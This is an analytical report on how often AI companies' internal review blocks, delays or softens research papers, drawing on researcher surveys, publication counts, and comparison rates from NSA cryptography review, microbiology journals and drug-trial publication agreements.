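Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey that asked AI researchers for their opinion of pre-publication review. The survey ran in September and October 2019, after OpenAI had announced GPT-2 but before it released the full model. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences, and 524 (17 percent) answered at least part of the survey.

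### Approval of review in 2019

Respondents first read that pre-publication review meant "a strong norm or policy to have discussions about the ethical implications of publication" for work with "some chance of adverse impacts". The discussions had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to affect real decisions, such as whether to leave out part of the research. Respondents then weighed the burdens, such as the time it would take researchers, and said how far they agreed with this statement: "Machine learning research institutions (including firms, governments, and universities) should practice pre-publication review."

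| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 76 | 20% |
| Somewhat agree | 147 | 39% |
| Somewhat disagree | 72 | 19% |
| Strongly disagree | 54 | 14% |
| Don't know | 24 | 6% |

In the survey, 59 percent of the 373 people who saw this question supported review. The question measured approval of review rather than experience of it, since people could answer even if an employer had never reviewed one of their papers.

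The definition is also much narrower than companies' actual review. It covers only ethical implications, not trade secrets or reputation, and it includes the authors in the discussion. A researcher who agreed with the statement was not endorsing the review of *Stochastic Parrots*, in which unnamed people judged the paper and its authors had no chance to revise it.

Respondents also said how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. Each person saw three items chosen at random from a list. Of the 172 people asked about a high-level description of the methods, 84 percent said researchers must always share it. Only 22 percent of the 143 people asked about the trained model said the same. Most respondents could therefore have accepted OpenAI's decision to publish GPT-2's methods but hold back the model.

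Zhang and colleagues don't break down the answers on pre-publication review by workplace, so support within companies could have been well above or below 59 percent. They do break down the answers on sharing, which respondents gave on a scale from 0 (it doesn't matter) to 5 (researchers must share it every time). For a high-level description of methods, the average was 4.81 among people in universities and 4.80 among people in industry. The widest gap was for trained models, where universities averaged 3.54 and industry 3.05. They found no significant differences between the two groups, though only 42 people from industry answered the question about models.

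The mailing list is a more serious limitation for research on blocked papers, because it included only people whose papers had appeared at a major conference. Someone whose employer had refused every paper would not have been on it, so even a question about experience would have missed the people most affected.

One set of answers gives a rough idea of how often disputes inside a company become public. The survey asked people who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of these 225 people, 69 percent said they would raise it with a superior, but only 34 percent said they would speak out anonymously to the media or online, and the same share said they would do so under their own names. People don't always do what they say they would, and weapons provoke stronger feelings than changes to a paper's wording, so the share of review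 disputes that reach a reporter is probably well below a third.

### Later surveys and interviews

A more useful survey would ask AI researchers whether internal review had blocked, delayed or softened their own work. Two searches of preprints posted since 2022 and one of the open web found no study that reports how often this happens, though one may exist.

The closest study is *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), which examined how researchers at technology companies deal with the possible harms of their work. It found that raising these harms can conflict with the company's interests and put a researcher's job at risk. Even researchers whose employers encouraged them to consider harms often had trouble communicating with product or compliance teams.

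The same researchers, like their university colleagues, worried that drawing attention to harms would make a conference less likely to accept the paper. An author may therefore tone down a paper for the conference's reviewers rather than the company's. A survey that asked only "Have you toned down a paper?" would not separate these reasons, so its results would overstate the effect of internal review by including changes that university authors make as well.

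Another interview study, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), covers secrecy about AI companies' models rather than their papers. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal and four expected public release. These forecasts don't show whether anyone had trouble publishing.

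Surveys can measure deterrence if they ask people what they have done. Ithaka S+R (2026), which studies higher education, found that 20 percent of the academics it surveyed had avoided certain research topics because of state laws and policies. In states with laws on "divisive concepts" or similar subjects, the figure was 29 percent. The 20 percent includes those states, so the rate elsewhere must be lower, which suggests that the laws made a difference. (Life scientists have answered comparable questions about delays in publishing.)

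A survey of AI researchers could compare companies with strict review to those with lenient review in the same way. But employees might be reluctant to answer because some contracts restrict criticism of the company. The researchers with the most to report may also have already left.

### Which subjects companies publish on

Publication counts don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the papers of five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with those of six American universities. The study covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

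Each institution got credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors. By this measure, the universities published 3,578 papers and the companies 1,527. Google DeepMind, which in this dataset includes the rest of Google, published 969 of the companies' papers. Microsoft published 369, and Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic published just over 60 each.

The companies' safety work concentrated on training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for keywords on eight high-risk subjects, and found them in 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'. The following table gives the number of papers on five of these subjects and, in brackets, their share of each group's total.

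| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

These figures don't suggest that companies simply suppress whatever embarrasses them. Companies devoted about twice as large a share of their papers to accuracy as universities did, even though their own products are notorious for hallucinations, the confident-sounding false statements that language models produce. The shares are about equal for flattery and persuasion. Companies' shares are furthest below universities' for misinformation and medicine, and universities have an obvious reason to publish more on medicine, since several run medical schools.

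The type of paper may matter more than the subject. A forum post, *On closed-door AI safety research*, suggests that a paper describing a safety problem without a solution may have more trouble getting through a company's review, because an unsolved problem looks bad. The post gives no cases. If this is right, companies would publish many papers on how to reduce hallucinations and few on how much damage hallucinations do, but a keyword search would count both kinds together.

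Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a school of thought that treats the model itself as the main danger, and so draws attention away from how people use it. Researchers who hold that view would choose the same subjects even if nobody reviewed their papers. A list of published subjects therefore doesn't show whether a subject is missing because researchers didn't want to study it or because their employer didn't let them publish.

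In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers from three companies into categories of safety research to see which ones the companies worked on. They warned that the lack of unpublished research was potentially a significant limitation. Part of their collection method also required the first author to list one of the companies as an affiliation. That rule leaves out a paper led by a university student on an internship who lists only the university, even if the company's staff did most of the work.

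### Why output can fall without suppression

Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of public papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite the Financial Times report on DeepMind's stricter rules as a possible reason. They also found notable declines at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. The three universities had no commercial embargo, so at least part of the decline must have another cause.

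The decline may not be real. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, studied AI preprints from 2021 through 2025 and found an unprecedented surge after the release of ChatGPT, with universities still the largest source. Both results can be true if the surge came from institutions outside the eleven that Strauss and colleagues chose. Alternatively, their main source, the research database OpenAlex, may not yet have added all the papers from 2024 when they collected their data, which would make recent output appear to fall at every institution.

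**The share of papers funded by large technology companies can fall while their number rises.** *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that this share fell from 11 percent in 2020 to 9 percent in 2022 at top AI conferences. If a conference grew from 1,000 papers to 1,500 over those years, and the number with such funding rose from 110 to 135, the share would fall by the same amount even though the companies funded about 23 percent more papers. According to the study, the decline does not necessarily mean less industry research, partly because of the growth in preprints.

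*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in industry authorship at five AI conferences, where the percentage of experimental papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had dropped notably by 2024. Both declines seem to have started before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the commercial race that followed can't have started them. Google's sensitive-topics review began in 2020, but extra checks on listed subjects at one company are unlikely to have changed the figures for the whole industry.

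As the industry's share of papers fell, the documentation of methods in industry papers improved relative to academic papers. Companies may have become more open, or they may have stopped publishing papers whose data and code they could not share, which would raise the average even if they documented their remaining papers no better than before.

**Priorities, mergers and staff.** Strauss and colleagues think DeepMind's change from a research laboratory into the home of Gemini probably contributed to its decline in published papers. Researchers who spend the year on a product have less to submit, however lenient the reviewers are. Mergers can also distort the counts. Papers under the name Google Brain would seem to disappear after April 2023, when Google merged it with DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues avoid this by counting Google and DeepMind together, but the effect of a rule that applied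 only to DeepMind would then be harder to detect among Google's other papers.

Staff moves can shift papers between companies without changing the total. Nicholas Carlini said he left DeepMind for Anthropic partly because of internal review. His move reduced DeepMind's future paper count and probably increased Anthropic's.

Strauss and colleagues included research posts from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic but excluded system cards, in which companies report many of their safety tests. They note that companies acknowledge the risk of persuasion in system cards, so the count of six company papers on behaviour understates what companies have disclosed about that risk. A company that moved its safety results from papers to system cards would seem to be publishing less on safety, even if it released every result.

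OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website. They didn't do this for Meta, whose low count is therefore probably an underestimate. They also noticed that their data seemed to lack the final version of a famous OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback, which had 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Given such gaps, the absence of a less well-known paper is poor evidence that a company blocked it.

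Dividing credit among authors has a similar effect, and it reduced their sample by about two-fifths. If a laboratory published 100 papers a year on its own and then began writing every paper with an equal number of university authors, its count would drop from 100 to 50 even if it still published 100 papers a year.

Affiliations are an unreliable guide. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports evidence that researchers with technology funding regularly fail to disclose their funding or affiliation. It also notes that journals do not usually require researchers to register technology studies in advance. Without a register of the studies that companies began, outsiders cannot check which ones never produced a paper.

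Delays are also hard to measure. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) found that papers by industry authors took about 30 percent longer to reach publication than papers by academics, with mixed teams in between. Differences this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven, so the evidence is weak. Industry authors also favoured a smaller number of prestigious venues, which could explain the longer wait. A measurement that starts when a preprint appears also leaves out internal review, which normally ends before authors post anything.

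### Comparing laboratories before and after a rule change

A stronger method is to take a laboratory that tightened its review on a known date and compare the change in its output with the change at similar laboratories that didn't. Suppose the laboratory published 200 papers in the year before the change and 140 in the year after, while output at the similar laboratories fell 10 percent, from 500 papers to 450. If the first laboratory had followed the same trend, it would have published 180 papers. The estimated effect of the tighter review is therefore a loss of 40 papers, since 20 of the 60-paper drop would have been expected anyway.

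This calculation removes anything that affects all the laboratories equally, such as a slow database or a change in conference deadlines. It assumes that their output would have moved in parallel without the new rule. A researcher can check whether it did so in earlier years, but can't prove that it would have continued to do so after the rule began.

Comparing the laboratory's paper counts across research subjects would also help. If a rule covers only "strategic" papers on generative AI, papers on other subjects should continue as before. A fall in both would point to a general cause, such as a loss of staff. However, moving staff to a product like Gemini would also mainly reduce papers on generative AI, so this comparison would not rule out the most plausible alternative explanation at DeepMind.

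Monthly counts of published papers could distinguish delays from refusals. An embargo lowers output only until the first held papers appear, whereas refusals would lower it for as long as the review rule lasted. Deterrence would probably lower output more gradually, because researchers take time to learn what reviewers dislike and may still have work in progress.

*Return of the solo author* (2026) is a good example of this kind of analysis on a different question. The share of scientific papers with a single author had been falling for decades, and the study found that the decline stopped around the release of ChatGPT. To test whether AI was responsible, its authors compared fields where AI could more easily replace a collaborator with fields where it couldn't, accounted for each author's publishing history, and looked at fields where the decline had continued. They still could not claim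 that AI was the cause, because other things had changed at the same time, such as the end of the pandemic surge in publishing.

Following individual authors would be especially useful in studies of AI companies because their researchers often move to competitors. If researchers who together write ten papers a year leave a strict laboratory for one in the comparison group, the first loses ten papers and the second gains ten. The gap between the laboratories grows by twenty, even though the same people are writing just as many papers. Tracking only the researchers who stayed would avoid this error, but the rule may affect them least.

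Choosing a comparison group is also difficult. Researchers have described tighter control at DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, and if all three became stricter at about the same time, comparing them with each other would understate the effect. Universities do not have such rules, but they also have less computing power and did not move their researchers to products when the commercial race began.

None of these publication counts includes such a comparison, and the known rule changes are not ideal for one. Google's sensitive-topics review began in June 2020, during the pandemic, and the full list of topics is not public. Reports of DeepMind's embargo appeared in April 2025 and described a rule already in force, but gave no clear starting date. The data from Strauss and colleagues end in March 2025. Meta's additional review at FAIR has the clearest starting date, about October 2025. More than a year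 of later papers is now available to count, although Meta was also pushing the laboratory towards product work during that time.

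## How often does review block or change papers in fields that keep records?

By 1982, the US National Security Agency had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers before publication and seen a security problem in two of them, or 4 percent. This is one of the few hazard reviews for which outsiders know both how many papers were reviewed and how many drew objections. The same kinds of figures exist for microbiology journals, and researchers who study clinical trials have worked out how many trials never led to a paper.

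### Cryptography papers sent to the NSA

The NSA's review grew out of a dispute over whether publishing cryptography papers was legal. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that such papers might break the law on exporting arms. Meyer gave only a home address, and the agency said he had written on his own initiative. The institute still held its symposium that October, and the government took no action. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a law restricting such research, but an internal NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival", as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts in *Stanford* magazine.

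Inman settled for voluntary review. A study group with eight academic members and one NSA lawyer rejected compulsory review and in January 1981 approved a two-year voluntary experiment. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the procedure. Authors could send the NSA a manuscript at the same time as they submitted it to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any change, cut or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals were free to ignore the outcome.

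Wallerstein, who gives the figure of 46 papers, writes that both problem cases ended "to the satisfaction of all parties" but doesn't describe what changed. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the mathematician Susan Landau reports that the agency received 35 papers and suggested "minor changes" to two, or nearly 6 percent. The counts may date from different months, or one may include papers that the other leaves out. Neither author mentions a paper that the agency stopped.

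With only 46 papers, the absence of blocked ones doesn't rule out occasional blocking. A reviewer who blocked one paper in 20 would have about a 9 percent chance of blocking none of the 46.

The 46 papers the NSA saw were a sizeable part of a field that published fewer than 100 a year, but some authors were much more willing than others to submit. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) routinely sent the agency all its results on cryptography. The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged its authors to submit papers but didn't ask whether they had. Anyone who expected an objection could skip the review and publish, so the NSA would probably have objected more often if it had read everything. The agency itself feared that it would miss a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough.

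The NSA could also object before the research began, because it read grant proposals on cryptography for the National Science Foundation. In the summer of 1980, Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA cipher. The agency had decided that the probable results would seriously harm national security if the authors published them openly. The foundation funded both researchers in the end, but Adleman's award required him to hold back any potentially classifiable result for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. (MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's case and negotiated a different version.)

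The NSA objected to two proposals in 1980 and then to two manuscripts under the voluntary scheme, so a count of manuscripts includes only half of these objections. The agency had also failed to object to Rivest's earlier proposal for the work that led to RSA, which was, according to its internal history, "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat".

The scheme lasted about a decade before it "fell apart", as Inman put it to Corrigan-Gibbs, because people had found so many uses for cryptography. The known figures cover only its first year or two, and no later count seems to be public.

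### Microbiology manuscripts

Biologists began similar checks after the anthrax letters of 2001. In early 2003, an informal group of 32 editors, most of them at American journals, agreed to modify or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefit to society. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) gives figures for two publishers. The American Society for Microbiology adopted the guidance, and in a sample of 16,000 manuscripts later submitted to its journals, 3 received an additional biosecurity review, or about one in 5,000. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of the 74,000 biology papers submitted between 2005 and 2008 as open to misuse, about one in 2,600, and rejected none of them for this reason.

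The society's figure counts papers that got a closer look, not papers that editors changed or refused. A complete lack of screening is also an unlikely explanation for the low number. *Biorisk Management Case Study* describes the society's current checks on its 16 journals. Software searches each manuscript for worrying words and phrases, including the names of germs and toxins on a US government list. Staff also go through a set of questions about possible misuse, and in-house experts make the final evaluation. The 16,000 earlier manuscripts may have had a simpler check.

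Many other journals had no procedure. Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals about dual-use research, which is legitimate work that someone could use to cause harm, and 155 replied. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, 7.7 percent of these (12 journals) had a written policy and 5.8 percent (9 journals) had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term. Another apparently thought that a dual-use policy meant using two methods of peer review. Editors who don't know what the term means will flag very few papers, even if they receive many dangerous ones.

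Rappert also finds the low numbers remarkable because the US government increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001, much of it for civilian work of the kind that might cause concern. Yet for a decade people kept citing the same handful of experiments. The Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of medical research, flagged only two applications between 2009 and early 2014, and rejected both on scientific merit.

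Refusals are a poor measure of what review does, because counting them would leave out one of those much-cited cases, in which review delayed two papers and nearly removed details from them. By late 2011, two research groups had submitted papers on how a modified H5N1 bird flu virus could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board recommended publishing them without certain details. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting heard more about the experiments in private and favoured publishing the full versions. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* reports that the journals published both papers, and that editors and advisory boards also decided to publish work on the 1918 flu and the synthesis of horsepox.

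American editors also had few alternatives to publishing in full. Since 1985, US policy has been that fundamental research is either open or classified. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* gives this as the reason editors have almost always published risky virus papers in full, usually after asking the authors for more detail on their safety precautions. Authors can still agree to remove material, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a new type of botulinum toxin after their authors took out the genetic sequence. The AI worm paper later left out parts of its method similarly.

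The NSA objected to about 4 percent of the papers it received, and Nature's editors flagged about 0.04 percent of their 74,000 submissions. The choice of denominator, rather than stricter review by the NSA, could account for nearly all of this hundredfold difference. Every paper the NSA received was about cryptography, while Nature's submissions came from all of biology, and most were probably of no use to a terrorist. If 1 percent of them (an invented figure) had dealt with dangerous germs and toxins, the 28 flagged papers would have come from a group of 740, and the rate would be 3.8 percent.

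### Drug companies' rights over trial results

Commercial interest is easier to study in medicine than in the NSA and Nature cases, where the objections and flags were not about protecting a product. Drug companies pay university doctors to test drugs and sign agreements about who may publish the results. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the written plans, or protocols, of 647 randomised trials with some company involvement, all of which ethics committees had approved between January 2000 and November 2003.

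Of these protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of them (86 percent), the company had the right to disapprove papers or at least to review them. Another 39 placed no constraint on the researchers, and 24 referred to a separate document that Kasenda and colleagues couldn't see.

The 86 percent covers both company vetoes over publication and rights to read and comment on a paper. Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count these separately but merged them because the wording was so ambiguous. They cite a smaller Danish study of 88 protocols, in which the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of the trials. The 86 percent also leaves out 191 protocols that mentioned no agreement. If those trials really had none, the share with a restriction falls to 61 percent.

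Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask the doctors whether a company had ever used such a right to hold them back, and say they can't estimate how far the agreements delayed papers, changed them or kept them out of print. Their figures do allow a rough check, though. Researchers published 240 of the 393 trials with a restriction (61 percent) and 28 of the 39 without one (72 percent). You'd expect a lower rate for restricted trials if companies were blocking papers, but the difference amounts to about four papers, since at 61 percent researchers would have published about 24 of the 39 unrestricted trials.

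In a larger comparison, 60 percent of trials led to a full article, both among the 547 for which companies took formal responsibility and among the 100 for which researchers did. Where a protocol mentioned an agreement, it restricted publication in 92 percent of the companies' trials and 26 percent of the researchers' trials. If vetoes were a major cause of missing papers, the companies' trials should have been published less often. However, companies may have had more money and staff to write papers, which could hide the effect of some vetoes.

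Of 268 published trials whose agreement was in the protocol, 197 (74 percent) led to a journal article that didn't mention it. Another 25 articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they liked, but 18 of those trials had a restriction in the protocol. Companies could also influence the text without using any contractual right, since 260 of the 388 articles had at least one company employee as a co-author.

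### How a complete list reveals missing papers

Kasenda and colleagues could count missing papers because each trial had left a record with an ethics committee before it produced any results. They worked roughly as follows:

1. They obtained the files of six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. A trial was in the files whether or not anyone later wrote it up.
2. They removed trials that had never started or were still running, since nobody could expect a paper from those. They also removed 247 trials with no company involvement, which left 647.
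3. They allowed plenty of time. They counted articles up to April 2013, more than nine years after the last approval, so that a slow paper would not look like a missing one.
4. They searched databases and trial registers for the articles, and two people independently checked that each article matched its protocol. Where the files and searches left doubt, the ethics committee sent the researchers a questionnaire.
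5. They found full articles for 388 trials. Subtracting these from 647 leaves 259 trials, or 40 percent, without one.

The list of studies has to exist before anyone decides what to publish. Jeff Dean's count doesn't meet this condition because it covers only Google's published papers on responsible AI. The people under study also shouldn't be able to remove themselves from the list. Kasenda and colleagues didn't ask researchers or companies for permission to read the protocols, because those with poor reporting habits might have refused.

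The count of 259 missing trials doesn't show how many papers the companies blocked. Kasenda and colleagues originally assembled these records to study trials that stopped early, and some of the 259 probably did. Journals may have rejected others, and some researchers may have lost interest in a dull result. Finding out how many papers the companies blocked would require recording why each one is missing, or comparing trials that differed only in the company's power over publication.

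A list can also reveal altered papers if it records what the authors originally planned or wrote. Kasenda and colleagues found the 18 articles with misleading statements about publication rights by comparing them with protocols, hundreds of which the ethics committees had on file. Reuters needed a leaked draft to show that Google's recommender-system paper had been altered.

### Rates by reason

| Review | Reason to intervene | Denominator | Numerator | Papers refused |
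|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's voluntary review, to 1982 (Wallerstein) | Danger | About 46 papers submitted | 2 with security implications (4%) | None mentioned |
| The same review (Landau) | Danger | 35 papers submitted | 2 with minor changes suggested (6%) | None mentioned |
| American Society for Microbiology, after 2003 (Rappert) | Danger | 16,000 manuscripts | 3 given extra review (0.02%) | Not stated |
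| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 (Rappert) | Danger | 74,000 biology manuscripts | 28 flagged (0.04%) | None for this reason |
| Companies' rights over trials approved 2000–2003 (Kasenda and colleagues) | Mainly commercial | 456 agreements | 393 allowing review or refusal (86%) | Unknown |

The 86 percent in the last row is the share of papers that a company had power over, while the other rows measure how often reviewers found a reason to use their power. The comparable figure for the NSA would be zero, because its scheme was voluntary and it could not have blocked any paper outright. The table therefore doesn't show how often commercial reviewers intervene, or whether they do so more often than hazard reviewers.

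The rows on danger are safer to compare. Reviewers looking only for danger objected to a few percent of papers in a field where most work was sensitive, and to a tiny fraction in a field where most wasn't. They asked for changes or more information much more often than they refused a paper.

### What carries over to AI companies

The finding that applies best to AI is that reviewers seldom block a paper for danger alone. If an AI company reported blocking a tenth of its papers as too dangerous, that rate would be far higher than in these records. The company might still be right, because its researchers could be working on unusually hazardous subjects, but outsiders would have good reason to ask whether danger was the real reason.

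A low average rate is also weak evidence of how review affects the rare paper that matters most. The NSA's "blockbuster" would have been one paper among dozens. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026 are close to what the agency had in mind.

The journals' rates are probably lower than the rate at which an employer's hazard reviewers would object to the same research. A journal exists to publish papers, and an exciting paper on a dangerous virus may bring it attention, whereas an AI company can do without a given paper and may lose an advantage by releasing it. A journal's refusal is also less serious, because the author can try another journal. And journals see only what authors and employers have already let through. If a laboratory kept its most worrying results to itself, Nature's editors could not have flagged them.

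Review is compulsory for the NSA's own employees. The NSA's *Prepublication Review* requires people affiliated with the agency to submit research papers, résumés, book reviews and even wedding announcements, unless the text has nothing to do with their affiliation or what they learned through it. The agency allows itself up to 30 business days. AI companies' review is much more like this than like the voluntary scheme under which academics sent in those 46 papers, since the companies' researchers can't choose which papers to submit. Compulsory review removes the bias that comes from authors holding back the papers they're worried about. It also gives reviewers less reason to limit what they ask for, because authors can't simply ignore them.

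One case of compulsory secrecy from the same period suggests that the outcome of a review depends heavily on whether authors can complain. In 1978, the US Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, to keep the principles of an encryption device secret. Breaking the order could have meant a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office did not explain why it had issued the order, how long it would last or how to appeal. It withdrew the order within about two months, after widely reported protests. (Davida later joined the study group on cryptography and was the only member to vote against even voluntary review.) An AI researcher whose employer refuses a paper is less likely to prompt such protests, because describing the refusal may breach a duty of confidentiality.

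In-house reviewers can also intervene earlier than outsiders. The NSA needed the National Science Foundation's cooperation to object to a project before it began, and the foundation could overrule the objection. Managers at an AI company can stop a project themselves, so rates based on finished manuscripts probably miss a larger share of interventions there than they did in 1980s cryptography.

The clinical trials are most like the commercial side of an AI company's review, although the doctors usually worked for universities, while AI researchers work for the company that reviews their papers. Kasenda and colleagues accept that a company may sometimes have a good reason to delay a paper, such as a pending patent or an unfinished larger trial, but they argue that such limits should be temporary. Their most useful result for readers of AI papers is that the articles seldom mentioned agreements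 that demonstrably existed. If AI papers are similar, the absence of a note about internal review is no evidence that the company made no changes.

None of these records covers review meant to protect an employer's reputation, which was the apparent reason for most of the known changes at Google in 2020. NSA reviewers had no reason to ask cryptographers for a more positive tone, and microbiology editors have no product to protect from criticism. The figures from these fields therefore can't show how often employers soften papers to protect their image, and the rate could be far above or well below 4 percent.

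## What do AI companies disclose about their reviews, and why are outcome figures missing?

Rates from cryptography, microbiology and medicine can't replace the AI companies' own records, which outsiders can't see. A company could publish totals in an annual report. Google has issued several on its AI Principles, the ethical charter it adopted in 2018. In the 2021 edition, Google wrote that it had published more than 3,300 research papers since 2018, including more than 500 on responsible innovation. It didn't give the number of papers that entered review or the number that reviewers changed, delayed or refused.

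### What Google counts

The total of 3,300 does not show how many other papers, if any, Google's reviewers refused. The same limitation applies to the 200 papers on responsible AI that Dean cited in 2020, and to the collection of more than 200 that, according to Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, the company put online in early 2022.

Titles don't reveal much either. One paper Google listed for 2021 was about the environmental impact of large models, which *Stochastic Parrots* had also discussed. Google was therefore willing to publish on the subject, but the listing doesn't show whether reviewers asked for changes.

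Google wrote in the 2021 report that it had changed its research review after "a prominent researcher left Google in the past year", presumably Gebru or Mitchell, but it didn't describe the new rules. Google was aiming for greater transparency, but it may have meant transparency for authors, since Gebru had asked who was judging the work. That would not require Google to publish any figures.

Google published other numbers, reporting that more than 19,000 employees had taken its courses on the AI Principles, more than 6,000 had tried a set of online puzzles about them, and the company had sponsored 114 conferences. It was vaguer about refusals, saying that a committee of four executives at Google Cloud had decided against "many" proposed projects for assessing people's creditworthiness.

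A large company can count its reviews and publish the total, as Google has done at least once. According to WinBuzzer, Google reported in an early update on its AI Principles that it had completed 100 reviews of its technology, and that some had led to changes in research on visual speech recognition, or computer lip-reading. These were reviews of projects rather than papers, and the number that led to changes is unclear.

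Google may have been keeping better records by 2022. Its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that the central team that carries out the AI Principles had moved into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, and compliance offices usually have to document their decisions. However, this team worked mainly on products, and a different part of the company may have kept the records on papers. Google has continued the series, issuing a Responsible AI Progress Report in 2026.

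### What has come out about each company

Much of what outsiders know about paper review at AI companies comes from staff, reporters and the companies' answers to criticism. The table summarizes this information.

| Company | Policy | Volume | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Dean described the standard review; Reuters obtained details of the sensitive topics | Published papers only, in the 2021 report | Dean wrote that papers "often require changes", without a count |
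| Google DeepMind | The company confirmed a change of policy; scientists supplied the details | No figure in its reply to the scientists | No figure in its reply to the scientists |
| OpenAI | Brundage wrote that he had helped draft publication policies | No figure in its replies to Brundage and Cunningham | A denial that it suppresses research |
| Anthropic | Carlini outlined which kinds of research it publishes | No figure in Carlini's outline | METR checked cuts to its risk reports, which are not research papers |
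| Meta | Two people described an additional review at FAIR | No figure in their account | No paper affected in their account |

A company may also have published a policy that nobody cited in these disputes, so the table doesn't reliably show which company is most open. The table's last column has no numbers.

### Contracts that restrict criticism

Researchers could supply some of the missing information, but contracts can make this risky. In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that some of DeepMind's London employees have contracts that bar them from criticising Google even after they leave. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the newspaper had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

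The clause became news because of a dispute about Google's military work. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that two DeepMind researchers resigned over that work in October, which led UK colleagues to check their own contracts. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned that month, spoke publicly despite the clause. She had been prepared to be fired for activism but thought that "being sued by Google is different", according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

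Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of DeepMind employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and that some compared the clause to Orwell's *1984*. One employee argued that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

Google said it doesn't plan to enforce the clause against former employees. A spokesperson added, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. According to Breese, an executive also gave UK staff the assurance about former employees. Google has dropped the restriction for new hires but hasn't changed existing contracts. Employees want it to change those too, because they don't think an executive's assurance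 determines what they may say.

Google's promise does little for its current researchers, who know most about how review works now. They also owe the company confidentiality, which removing the ban on criticism wouldn't change. A researcher who says "The company refused my paper on this subject" states a fact without criticizing the company, but may still reveal confidential information. The clause therefore probably suppresses opinions about why reviewers refused a paper more than it hides the refusal itself. Its effect on what outsiders know about review is an inference, because none of these reports mentions a researcher who kept quiet about a paper because of the clause.

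OpenAI's earlier exit agreement was harsher. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 that it forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. Anyone who refused to sign it or broke it could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Willison reproduces this description on his blog.

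Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him acknowledging that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so and saying it should never have been there. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and confirmed that it was releasing most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

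The phrase "a majority" doesn't specify how many people the agreement still bound. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that those people would not be able to say they were bound. This makes blocked papers hard to count, because under the original terms a former researcher who declined to answer a survey couldn't explain why, and would look the same as someone who had nothing to report.

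### Decisions that leave no usable record

If a company decided to publish outcome figures tomorrow, it might find that its records were inadequate.

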